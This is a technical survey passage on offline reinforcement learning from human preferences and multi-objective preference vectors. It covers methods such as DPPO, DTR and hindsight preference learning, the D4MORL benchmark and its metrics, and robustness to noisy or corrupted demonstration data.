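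An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, use neither a reward nor a preference input. Their method, DPPO, measures the distance between a policy and a segment. At each step, it takes the average difference between the action the policy would choose and the recorded action, and then it averages over the segment. A good policy should be closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one, so DPPO maximises:

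log sigmoid(λ × distance to rejected − distance to preferred)

The factor λ is slightly awkward but necessary. Suppose a policy's distances to the preferred and rejected segments are 1 and 2. If λ were 1, a policy with distances of 3 and 4 would get the same score, so the score would not penalise a policy for drifting away from all recorded behaviour. With λ = 0.5, the closer policy scores higher, because the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0 for that policy and −1 for the more distant one.

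DPPO moves a single policy away from rejected behaviour, much as DPO lowers the relative probability of rejected answers. This isn't conditioning, because nobody can change the policy's preference at run time. A conditioned policy also learns the rejected behaviour and produces it when given a different input.

An and colleagues' method still needs a kind of preference model. To make use of the unlabelled log, they train a classifier on the few hundred human comparisons and apply it to new pairs of segments. An extra loss term trains the classifier to predict a near tie when two segments are shifted by only a few steps. Without this term, its predictions changed sharply between almost identical segments. The classifier's task is easier than a reward model's because it only has to predict people's choices, which the labels record directly, and doesn't have to divide the credit between steps.

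On six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, the Preference Transformer with IQL 67.8, and IQL with true rewards 82.7. The largest difference was on the task where a robot hand manipulates a pen. DPPO averaged 75.7, the Preference Transformer 48.0, and IQL with true rewards 52.6. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. This fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' finding that a decision transformer did best on the pen task with only 25 demonstrations.

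### How a learned reward leads to bad stitching

A reward model can rank every compared pair correctly and still assign the wrong reward to individual steps. In a truck example with the same structure as one that Tu and colleagues use, the learned reward is correct except on the road from the depot to the port, where it is 2 too high.

| Recorded drive | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
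| Home, bridge, port | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Home, depot, yard | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Village, depot, port | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Both columns rank the drives in the same order, so a few comparisons between whole drives won't reveal the error. A value-based method planning a trip from home can combine the road to the depot with the overrated road to the port. It estimates the return as 2 + 4 = 6 and chooses this route over the bridge, but the true return is 2 + 2 = 4. A return-conditioned policy given a target return of 5, the highest recorded from home, takes the bridge and gets 5.

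Offline value-based methods usually guard against unfamiliar actions, but that doesn't prevent this mistake, because every road in the trip is in the log. The mistake comes from trusting the learned reward on a combination of roads that no person has judged. Conditioning's inability to stitch, a weakness in the previous section, protects against this mistake.

DTR, a method from Tu and colleagues, tries to get the benefit of both approaches. It fits three reward models, rescales the output of each, and labels the log with their average. A decision transformer then learns from the labelled log, and a Q function learns alongside it. The transformer only imitates at first, but the loss gradually gives more weight to choosing actions with high Q values, so the policy learns the recorded trajectories before it starts to combine them.

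At run time, DTR feeds its policy five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the data, and executes the resulting action with the highest Q value. It has no true rewards to subtract from the targets, so it lowers each target by a fixed amount at each step.

On nine locomotion datasets with crowd workers' labels, DTR averaged 82.9. With learned rewards, a plain decision transformer averaged 67.5 and IQL 73.3, so caution alone didn't help. QT, which also combines a decision transformer with a Q function, averaged 78.3 with learned rewards. More than half of DTR's lead over IQL therefore comes from that combination, and the rest from the gradual weighting and the rescaled rewards. The maximum weight on Q values varied from 0.001 to 3 between datasets, so it needs tuning for each task, much as a target return does.

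A stricter theoretical remedy is to consider every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Tu and colleagues prove a performance bound for this approach but don't use the approach in DTR, because the set of models is hard to construct with neural networks. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also gives a bound for a pessimistic method that fits step-by-step rewards to comparisons.

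### How a learned reward mistakes luck for skill

In Gao and colleagues' example, an agent can gamble or play safe. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state. In the four comparisons, a lucky gamble beats the safe action twice and an unlucky gamble once, and the safe action beats an unlucky gamble once.

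The usual reward model splits the credit for a win between the decision to gamble and the good state that followed. Because lucky gambles are heavily overrepresented in these comparisons, the decision to gamble can receive a high reward. The model predicted every comparison correctly in all 500 runs, but in almost half of those runs it rated gambling above playing safe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the later reinforcement learning stage might still find the right policy, because it also accounts for how often gambling leads to the bad state.

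Their method, hindsight preference learning, makes the reward of an action depend on what happened next. It has three stages:

1. A network learns from the unlabelled log to compress the steps that follow an action into a code, and to predict which codes are likely after each state and action.
2. A reward model learns from the human comparisons, with the code as an extra input.
3. For every step in the log, the algorithm samples likely futures, computes the reward under each, and takes the average.

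If the gamble is worth +1 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad one does, its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Hindsight preference learning estimates how people value each outcome from the comparisons, and how often each outcome occurs from the much larger unlabelled log. It averages over luck when computing the reward, whereas dichotomy of control, described earlier, removes luck from the policy's input.

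On the four locomotion datasets with Kim and colleagues' labels, the method averaged 90.0, compared with 80.6 for the Preference Transformer and 77.7 for the simple reward. All three were followed by IQL. The method also did better on most tasks where the comparisons came from trajectories of a different quality from those in the unlabelled log.

### Comparisons as the policy's input

All the methods above learn one task from one set of comparisons. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train a transformer on many related tasks, with some comparisons from each task attached as input. The user of a new task supplies comparisons of at most three recorded trajectories, and the policy adapts without any change to its weights. They tried three versions:

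- **DP²T** learns to predict the best action for each training task, given the comparisons. This is conditioning in its plainest form, but somebody has to know the best actions during training.
- **ICPO** learns from comparisons between two actions in the same state. Its loss is much like DPO's, except that the policy also receives the comparisons as input. A factor below 1 on the rejected action keeps the policy from concentrating on avoiding bad actions.
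- **ICRG** learns from comparisons between whole trajectories. It trains a reward model that itself takes comparisons as input, and uses the predicted rewards to train the policy.

The test tasks were finding a hidden goal on a grid and moving a robot hand to a target, with goals that the model hadn't seen in training. On the robot task, ICPO outperformed a similar transformer trained with true rewards and the best actions. However, its programmed labels favoured whichever action had the higher advantage under the best possible policy, so each label contained information about long-term consequences that a human labeller would rarely have.

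Comparisons of whole trajectories are closer to what people can provide. The results with these were weaker. On the robot task, ICRG, the version with a reward model, consistently outperformed DP²T, even though DP²T had trained on the best actions.

### What the scores can settle

The table gives average scores on the two Hopper and two Walker datasets that most of these papers share. Results in the two rows marked with an asterisk are based on 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers, while the other learned methods used Kim and colleagues' 100 to 500 comparisons. Where several groups ran the same method, the table lists each result. The scores date from 2023 and 2024, so they show how the designs compared then but are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

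| Method | What the comparisons train | Preference input at run time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward, then IQL | A reward for each state and action | None | 62.4 (Kim), 77.7 (Gao) |
| Preference Transformer, then IQL | A weighted reward that depends on history | None | 83.7 (Kim), 70.2 (An), 80.6 (Gao) |
| Hindsight preference learning, then IQL | A reward that depends on the future | None | 90.0 |
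| DPPO | A classifier of segment pairs, which then guides the policy | None | 85.0 |
| OPPO | The ideal code and the encoder | The ideal code | 95.6 |
| Decision transformer with learned reward* | A reward for each state and action | A target return | 84.4 |
| DTR* | Three reward models | Five target returns | 98.1 |
| In-context preference learning | One policy for many tasks and, in ICRG, a reward model | Comparisons from the new task | Not run |
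| True reward, then IQL | Nothing | None | 84.4 (Kim), 91.7 (An), 99.7 (Gao) |

Reported scores for the same Preference Transformer, trained on the same human labels, range from 70.2 to 83.7. Those for IQL with the true rewards vary by 15 points. The disagreement is larger on one pen dataset, where An and colleagues report 53.0 for the Preference Transformer and Gao and colleagues report 11.2. Gao and colleagues note that choices such as how to rescale the rewards can have a large effect. A ten-point gap between two rows is therefore weak evidence that one design is better. For example, OPPO beats training on the true rewards if we use Kim and colleagues' figure for true-reward training, but not if we use Gao and colleagues' figure.

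Researchers continue to develop both kinds of method. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) divides the field into methods with and without reward models, and lists the Preference Transformer among those without, even though that model assigns a reward to every step. *PrefO2O* (2026) describes fitting a reward to comparisons as the standard setup. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains a policy directly on comparisons. *SP3O* (2026) also uses no reward model, but it collects new trajectories and comparisons as it learns, so it addresses a different problem from the fixed-dataset test.

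The mazes would be a more informative test than more locomotion tasks because they require stitching, which favours a reward model followed by value learning. The Preference Transformer scored 49.3 on the mazes, not far below the 58.8 that IQL achieved with true rewards. The main comparisons for OPPO and DPPO omit the mazes, in DPPO's case because An and colleagues had found a serious bug in the simulator. The evidence that a policy does not need a reward model therefore comes mostly from tasks where imitating good trajectories already works well.

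## Does a preference vector help when objectives conflict?

A preference vector helps most when a log mixes demonstrators with different goals and no other input indicates whom to imitate. On expert data from D4MORL, the main benchmark, adding the vector raised behaviour cloning from 18% to 77% of the demonstrators' score. A decision transformer also gained a lot on expert data, but very little when the demonstrators' actions were noisy. Newer work has also found that weighted sums can't express every sensible trade-off, and that a policy may produce a good range of trade-offs without giving each user the one they asked for.

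### How to score a set of trade-offs

Suppose a truck can make four drives, each with a score for time and a score for energy. Higher is better for both.

| Drive | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Nobody should choose D, because B is better on both objectives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so they make up the Pareto front, the set of undominated outcomes. Which of the three is best depends on the user.

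Hypervolume measures how much the front covers. With two objectives, it is the area of all outcomes above a reference point, here zero on both scores, that at least one drive matches or beats. Drive A covers a strip 1 wide and 4 high. B adds a strip 2 wide and 3 high, and C adds one that is 1 wide and 1 high, so the total is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring outcomes on the front are. The time scores 1, 3 and 4 have gaps of 2 and 1, and the energy scores have gaps of 1 and 2. The squares of all four gaps add up to 10, and dividing by the two neighbouring pairs gives a sparsity of 5. Lower sparsity is better because it gives users a finer choice of outcomes.

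A policy can score well on either measure without following users' preferences. One that ignores the user and always makes drive B has a hypervolume of 9 out of 11. One that gives drive A to hurried users, drive C to thrifty users and drive B to everyone else gets the full 11, even though hurried and thrifty users get the opposite of what they want. Sparsity is close to zero if all the outcomes are nearly the same, so Zhu and colleagues compare it only between models that respond to the preference and have similar hypervolumes.

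### How D4MORL was built

D4MORL, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, contains 1.8 million trajectories from six simulated robot tasks. Three of the tasks trade speed against energy use. In the fourth, a four-legged robot trades distance in one direction against distance in another. In the fifth, a one-legged hopper trades running against jumping, and the sixth adds energy saving as a third objective for the hopper.

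The demonstrators were policies that an evolutionary algorithm had trained for each task, from about 70 for the four-legged robot to 2,445 for the three-objective hopper. For each sampled preference, the researchers ran the policy whose returns on the objectives were closest in proportion to that preference. For example, a preference of 0.6 and 0.4 would select a policy that earned about 60% of its total return on the first objective. The preference label therefore describes the returns the demonstrator achieved as well as the intended trade-off.

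The expert data follow these policies exactly. In the amateur data, each action has a 65% chance of being multiplied by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65. For the swimming robot, the remaining 35% of actions are completely random. The noise made the two-objective hopper fall early, which shortened its average episode from 500 steps to 388. The preference labels are correct in both datasets.

Each kind of data comes in three versions, with preferences spread evenly over the feasible range, partly clustered, or tightly clustered around the middle. The main results use the even spread. Zhu and colleagues tested each two-objective model at 501 evenly spaced preferences and trained every model three times.

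The table shows hypervolume as a percentage of the demonstrators' hypervolume, averaged over the six tasks. MODT is the multi-objective decision transformer, and MORvS is the small network whose input covers only the current step.

| Method | Expert data, no vector | Expert data, with vector | Amateur data, no vector | Amateur data, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18 | 77 | 22 | 87 |
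| MODT | 64 | 96 | 73 | 79 |
| MORvS | 84 | 98 | 85 | 103 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 34 | 64 | 30 | 69 |

### What the vector adds with expert data

Every method did better with the vector on every expert dataset. The largest gains came on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. MODT(P), the version with the vector, reached a hypervolume of 4.89 million, compared with 0.65 million without it. Behaviour cloning reached 3.74 million with the vector and 0.07 million without it. The demonstrators' hypervolume was 5.21 million.

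Behavior cloning gives the clearest comparison because, without the preference vector, the policy has no information about how the demonstrator weighed the objectives. If that policy is trained with squared error, it averages the actions of fast and energy-saving demonstrators, and the resulting gait may not keep the robot upright.

Even without the vector, MODT and MORvS receive a separate return-to-go for each objective, and these returns reveal much of the preference. This was apparently enough for MORvS on Walker2d, where it scored 5.10 million without the vector and 5.14 million with it. MODT failed with the same information, so a network won't necessarily use the information in its input.

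The scores for conservative Q-learning (CQL) probably understate what value-based methods can do. With the preference vector, CQL scored 3.3 million on the expert hopper data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) built and tuned their own multi-objective version in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. It scored 17.1 million, still below the 19.7 million they measured for MORvS(P).

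### Correct labels, noisy actions

With amateur data, MORvS(P) beat the demonstrators on three tasks, matched them on Walker2d and fell about 10% short on the two hopper tasks. The kind of noise may partly explain these results. The random factor averages 1, so a network trained with squared error can approximately recover the expert's action by averaging over many noisy ones. Mistakes biased in one direction would not cancel out.

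The decision transformer's results were much less stable. On Walker2d, it scored 3.10 million with the vector (MODT(P)) and 3.76 million without it (MODT). On the three-objective hopper, it scored 10.4 billion with the vector and 16.4 billion without it. The table still shows a small average gain from the vector, but excluding the swimming robot reduces that gain to about one percentage point, with averages of 79% with the vector and 78% without it.

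Three training runs are too few to be sure that the vector did harm. On Walker2d, both versions have a standard error of 0.34 million, so the difference of 0.66 million between them could be chance. The weakness of MODT(P) itself is better established, since Lin and colleagues reran it on the same data and got 3.17 million. Its outcomes on this data also left large gaps, with a sparsity about 85 times that of MORvS(P) in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

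The cause may be a combination of unfamiliar target returns and noisy past actions, though neither paper tested this. The target returns came from expert data, so a model trained on amateur data has to aim for returns it has rarely seen. The decision transformer also looks back over 20 steps of noisy actions. Neither factor seems to be enough alone, because MORvS(P) also had to aim for rarely seen returns, and behaviour cloning also looked back over 20 noisy steps but gained as much from the vector as it had on expert data. The labels are correct, so mislabelling can't be the cause.

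A correct preference label remains useful when actions are noisy, but the benefit depends on the network. We can't learn from D4MORL what happens when the labels are wrong.

The vector's benefit also depends on how widely the preferences are spread. On amateur data for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, cloning without the vector improved from 2.92 to 4.05 million as the preferences went from evenly spread to tightly clustered, because there was less disagreement to average over. Cloning with the vector fell from 5.46 to 4.75 million, because the clustered data contain fewer of the possible trade-offs. The vector's benefit therefore shrank from 2.54 to 0.70 million.

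### When other people's preferences mislead the policy

One might expect value-based methods to cope better with conflicting demonstrators, since they can score every action by the user's own weights. But offline methods also need something to keep them close to the data, and a common choice is a cloning term. The policy maximises

Q(s, a) − κ × (distance from the recorded action)

where Q uses the user's weights and κ sets the strength of the cloning. If half the drivers in a log were saving energy, this term pulls a hurried user's policy towards their slow driving. Lin and colleagues call such trajectories preference-inconsistent demonstrations.

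They trained one policy for each extreme preference on D4MORL data. When both policies used the whole dataset, they had almost the same returns, and both did worse than the demonstrators. Results improved steadily as trajectories with preferences far from each policy's target were removed. Reducing κ did not help, and in some runs the value estimates grew without limit.

Lin and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to filter the data. They assume that nobody recorded the demonstrators' preferences, so they estimate each one from the trajectory's returns:

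estimated preference = return vector / sum of its entries (ignoring signs)

In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5) for drive B and (0.8, 0.2) for drive C. Each user's policy then learns only from trajectories whose estimated preference is close to that user's.

The second remedy is a cloning term that can represent several behaviours in the same state, so that it doesn't pull the policy towards their average. Lin and colleagues tried a variational autoencoder, which uses a random code to choose between behaviours, and a diffusion model. The table shows average hypervolume over the five two-objective tasks, again as a percentage of the demonstrators'.

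| Cloning term | Amateur data, no filter | Amateur data, filtered | Expert data, no filter | Expert data, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 59 | 107 | 70 | 95 |
| Variational autoencoder | 83 | 107 | 71 | 94 |
| Diffusion | 110 | 110 | 82 | 92 |

The filter mattered more than the choice of model. With it, training with simple squared error came close to diffusion on amateur data and slightly beat it on expert data. Diffusion made the filter unnecessary only on amateur data.

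The filter had an advantage on this benchmark, however, because Lin and colleagues estimate a preference from the proportions of the returns, the same proportions that Zhu and colleagues had used to match demonstrators to preferences. The estimate would be less accurate in a log where people often fail to get what they want.

With diffusion, Lin and colleagues' method beat MORvS(P) on four of the five amateur datasets but only two of the five expert ones, as one would expect if value estimates help to improve on flawed demonstrations and add little to good ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because MORvS(P) had the true preference labels, while Lin and colleagues' method used 30 trial runs for each preference to set the strength of the cloning term, which a purely offline learner couldn't do.

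### When the log shows only one preference

Most logs come from people or programs with a fixed aim. To imitate this, Lin and colleagues took nine D4RL datasets, generated by policies trained on a single reward, and recalculated the rewards as separate scores for speed and energy. Their diffusion method did better than the best outcomes in the data on all nine. MORvS(P), which had to use estimated preferences here, did worse than the data on four. On the medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the hypervolume was 35.6 million for the diffusion method, 11.7 million for MORvS(P) and 13.2 million for the data.

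If the log records the reward for each objective, a value-based learner can rescore every step for a user unlike any of the demonstrators. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to agents that collect their own data. It relabels stored experience with other preference vectors, so a run made for one user also helps train the policy for others. Relabelling would be a mistake in imitation learning, because a slow drive relabelled "in a hurry" would teach the policy to drive slowly for hurried users.

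Value learning alone wasn't enough, though. Lin and colleagues' version of CQL scored only 11.9 million on the same HalfCheetah data.

Newer methods also aim to serve users whose preferences the data cover poorly. *MODULI* (2024) plans with a diffusion model and adds a module that shifts the model's output towards preferences outside the training data. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conditions on the preference vector and the returns-to-go, and lists thin coverage, noisy trajectories and a shortage of data near the Pareto front as the main obstacles.

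Scores on D4MORL's expert data have little room to improve. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*, Khan, Nahim and colleagues (2026) report that their method reaches 98.9% of the upper bound on the two-objective hopper task, compared with 96.0% for MODULI. MORvS(P) had already reached about 97% of the demonstrators' score in 2023.

### What a weighted sum cannot ask for

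So far, the preference vector has held the weights in a weighted sum of the objectives. In the truck example, a user who puts weight w on time scores drive A at 4 − 3w, B at 3 and C at 1 + 3w. A is best when w is below 1/3, C when it is above 2/3, and B in between, so every drive on the front is best for some w.

Now suppose drive B is impossible. Nothing else dominates D, so D joins the front, and it is the obvious choice for somebody who wants a balanced drive. But D scores 2 for every w, while the better of A and C always scores at least 2.5, so no weights make D the best choice. This happens wherever the front bends inwards.

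Randomising partly solves the problem. A policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss averages 2.5 on both objectives, which beats D. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may randomise, the attainable average returns form a convex shape with flat sides, and weighted sums can find every point on its front. A haulier with a thousand deliveries can expect to get close to these averages, but somebody who makes one trip gets either A or C.

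Even then, weights are a poor control. With A, C and their mixtures available, the best policy is always A when w is 0.49 and always C when it is 0.51. At exactly 0.5, every mixture is equally good. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a different measure of utility:

utility = −τ × log(sum over objectives of exp(weight × (ideal − achieved) / τ))

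The ideal for each objective is a score at least as high as any the policy could achieve on it. When the smoothing parameter τ is small, the utility is roughly minus the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. With an ideal of 4 for both objectives and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 1.5 for drives A and C, 1 for D and 0.75 for the coin toss. The user therefore gets the coin toss, or D if the policy can't randomise. As τ approaches zero, a user with weight w on time gets drive C with probability w, so a small change in the weights changes behaviour only slightly.

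A formula like this is harder to optimise because dynamic programming relies on the value of a trajectory being the sum of its steps. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that this no longer holds when the utility isn't linear. If a user cares about the lower of two totals, for example, steps that score (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each worth 0 alone but 2 together. Random outcomes add to the difficulty. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small task in which an agent takes the fastest action that meets a minimum score on average, and ends up with a policy that another policy dominates.

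Kubo and colleagues get round this by working in rounds. In each round, they calculate how much a little more of each objective would increase the utility, given what the policy achieves now. They use these amounts as ordinary weights for one round, so rewards add up again, and then update the policy:

new(a) ∝ old(a) × exp(Q(s,a)/α)

This is the KL-penalised optimum from earlier, with the previous policy as the reference. For problems small enough to list every state, the shortfall in utility after k rounds is provably at most proportional to 1/k. The proof does not cover neural networks.

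The neural version is one network that takes the vector as input and learns by trial and error. On eight tasks with a limited set of actions, it had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods, compared with 4.25 for weighted sums. On expected utility, which averages over users, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The method is mainly useful for users who want a balance, because a user whose preferences are a weighted sum doesn't need the extra outcomes.

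A policy trained by imitation could avoid the problem more simply. If the log contains drive D, a return-conditioned policy can learn to reproduce it when given the target (2, 2), even if no weights favour D. But in Zhu and colleagues' system, the linear regression described earlier sets the target from the user's weights. For a log of A, C and D, a straight line would probably miss D. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preferences other than weighted sums may need a different way of choosing the target.

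### Does the policy do what the vector asks?

A method can score high on hypervolume even if it offers every user the same outcome. Khan and colleagues report an example from Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. CQL with weighted rewards achieved 92% of the hypervolume in the dataset, although it found only one outcome. Their own method found 15 outcomes and achieved 90%.

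*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two measures that catch such failures. One is the proportion of the policy's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes. The other, the ordering score, measures how consistently the result for an objective rises when only the weight on that objective is raised. It is a rank correlation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The benchmark has 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources between competing demands.

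The measures often give conflicting results. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 9% to 22% of its outcomes were undominated. A user who tried one setting on those problems would therefore probably get an outcome where another setting could improve at least one objective without worsening any other.

The disagreement was largest on problems with 100 resources and 100 demands. On one of them, replacing a plain network with one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, but the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54. If the rescaling is the usual linear one, 0.5 means no relationship, so the network with the higher hypervolume produced results that barely followed users' preferences.

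All the methods struggled with fronts that bend inwards or have gaps. On one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. An agent with an intermediate preference tended to produce a few units and stop, which used up resources and earned no reward. As the preference vector changes smoothly on this problem, the agent's behaviour needs to jump suddenly, but neural networks tend to change their output gradually.

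Control is easier to check when the preference is a single number. In *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026), the user sets a value from 0 (cautious) to 1 (willing to take risks), and a planner chooses a series of waypoints from start to goal. *MoMo* labels each recorded trajectory with its average risk over its riskiest steps, such as those closest to an obstacle, because averaging over the whole trip would hide a brief near miss among many safe steps.

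The rank correlation between the setting and the cost of the planned waypoints was 0.99 for a point moving on a plane among obstacles and 0.82 for a four-legged robot with a 29-number state. As in several earlier experiments, how the preference entered the network mattered. MoMo uses it to rescale the values in every hidden layer and to adjust its predictions of which states follow which. When Syed and colleagues instead appended the number to the state, one version reached a correlation of 0.87 on the four-legged robot, but its waypoints fitted the recorded trajectories much less well than MoMo's. A planner can therefore respond to a preference and still produce a route that the robot couldn't follow. These scores also describe only plans, which a separate controller would still have to carry out.

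## What happens with noisy demonstrations and with expert data?

Conditioning works well despite bad actions if they lowered the recorded return, because the preference input then separates bad behaviour from good. On small datasets, decision transformers also tolerate errors in the recorded states and rewards better than value-based methods usually do. Randomly flipped quality labels weaken the effect of conditioning but don't reverse it. If all the demonstrators are equally good, a return or quality label adds almost no information, and conditioning on it reduces to behaviour cloning. A preference vector can still help, because equally good experts may want different things.

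"Noise" covers three different faults. A driver may take a wrong turn that the log records correctly, a faulty sensor may record the wrong speed or electricity bill for a good drive, or a customer may mark a good delivery as bad.

### Bad actions

Suppose careful drivers made half the drives in a log and delivered on time in 80% of them, while careless drivers made the other half and delivered on time in 10%. Behaviour cloning copies careless driving half the time. Careful drivers made 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, of the on-time drives, so a policy conditioned on delivering on time mostly copies them.

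This works only because careless driving affects punctuality. If every driver makes the same number of small mistakes, all the returns fall by a similar amount, and the label is of little use for identifying which actions were mistakes. A value-based method can in principle evaluate each action separately, but it must first learn accurate values from the same log.

*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared decision transformers, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and behaviour cloning on many kinds of data. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for simulated running robots and success rates in percent for a simulated robot arm that people controlled remotely.

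| Data | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Running robots, all reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, least skilled people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

The first two rows use the same states and actions. Moving the reward to the end of the episode halved CQL's score but lowered the decision transformer's by only about one point, probably for the same reason as in the earlier key-and-door task.

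Bhargava and colleagues also sorted the running-robot trajectories by return and trained on the best part of the data. On one group of datasets, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data and the decision transformer with about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the decision transformer's. CQL therefore makes better use of a small, good dataset with frequent rewards, while a decision transformer is safer when nobody has sorted the data.

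In another test, they doubled each dataset by adding data from random behaviour. The decision transformer and CQL lost less than 10% of their scores on average, and cloning lost the most. CQL's scores changed much more on some individual tasks. On the skilled person's demonstrations, it lost nearly all its success at lifting a cube but almost doubled its success at moving a can.

The differences were larger on longer tasks. On the longest of four arm tasks, cloning the skilled person's demonstrations succeeded 29.3% of the time, the decision transformer 1.3%, and CQL never. When random data was mixed in, the decision transformer did best on the arm tasks and cloning did poorly. Conditioning therefore helped when the data contained bad behaviour to filter out. Otherwise it hurt, or at least didn't help.

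When Bhargava and colleagues added strong random disturbances to the robots' actions at run time, CQL's performance fell the least among policies trained on mixed-quality data. CQL also did best on a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 numbers, averaging 55.8 against 43.2 for the decision transformer.

Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated part of this comparison on another simulated arm, with the goal as an additional input. Their decision transformer still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the harder tasks when only a quarter of the data came from an expert and the rest was random. Below a quarter, performance fell sharply. On pure expert data, it beat cloning by at most 3.6 percentage points. Both results fit the earlier pattern, but the experiment included no offline value-based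 method and did not test cloning on the mixed data, so it can't show how much of the resistance to random data came from conditioning.

### Errors in the recorded data

Corrupted data are a different problem because the log no longer matches what happened. It may pair a return with an action that nobody took, or an action with a state that never occurred. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, corrupted 30% of the steps in a log. To corrupt a state, they shifted each of its numbers by a random amount of up to one standard deviation.

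Xu and colleagues also made the datasets small, using 10% of the usual trajectories for the running robots and 1% for a robot hand. The data for a set of kitchen tasks was already small. The table shows average scores over nine datasets. RIQL is a version of implicit Q-learning designed to resist data corruption, and RDT is the robust decision transformer that Xu and colleagues propose.

| What they corrupted | Cloning | CQL | RIQL | Decision transformer | RDT |
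|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 27.2 | 2.8 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Actions | 26.6 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Rewards | 38.9 | 3.8 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |

Cloning ignores rewards, so its score of 38.9 with corrupted rewards is also its score on clean data. Corrupting the states or the actions lowered that score by about 30%.

CQL scored about zero on the robot-hand tasks no matter what Xu and colleagues corrupted, so the tiny datasets may have hurt it as much as the corruption did. With corrupted rewards on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, CQL scored 30.4 and the decision transformer scored 9.3. The results support using a decision transformer for a small, corrupted dataset, but they don't show that value learning always suffers more from corruption.

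A return can tolerate faulty rewards partly because it adds up many of them. Suppose each of 100 steps earns a reward of 1, and 30 of the recorded rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The total is then typically off by √30, or about 5.5 out of 100. A meter that reads too low only for some drivers would do more harm, because its errors wouldn't cancel.

In value-based methods, an error in one recorded state can also spread to the estimates for earlier states, because these methods build each value estimate on the next one. Architecture matters too. When Xu and colleagues used a transformer for RIQL's policy network, RIQL performed considerably better but still didn't outperform RDT.

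RDT adds three repairs to the decision transformer, and also learns to predict rewards:

1. During training, it randomly drops some of the numbers in the vectors that represent returns, states and actions. This discourages the model from relying on any single number that may be wrong.
2. It gives less weight to recorded actions and rewards that differ greatly from its predictions. The weight is exp(−β × error²), so with β = 1 an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gets 0.02.
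3. If an error is far outside the usual range, it replaces the recorded action or reward with its own prediction and recalculates the returns-to-go where necessary.

The second repair appeared to help most, but no single repair worked as well as all three together. RDT's gain over the standard decision transformer was largest when Xu and colleagues chose the errors in the actions to do as much damage as possible, with RDT scoring 45.3 and the standard model 22.1.

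The last two repairs treat surprising data as probably wrong, which could cause trouble in a log with conflicting preferences. If one driver in twenty drives slowly to save energy and no input identifies that aim, the model will predict that driver's actions badly and may "correct" them to match everyone else's. Xu and colleagues tested only tasks with a single objective, so they didn't measure this risk.

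### Wrong preference labels

Suppose that each quality label has a probability e of being flipped. An action can receive the label "good" in two ways, by being good and keeping its label or by being bad and having its label flipped:

P(labelled good) = (1 − e) × P(good) + e × (1 − P(good)) = e + (1 − 2e) × P(good)

If two equally common actions succeed 90% and 30% of the time, a policy conditioned on correct "good" labels picks the better one with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, the actions are labelled "good" 74% and 38% of the time, and the probability of picking the better one falls to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.38) = 0.66. The policy's true success rate drops from 75% to about 70%, still above the original behaviour's 60%.

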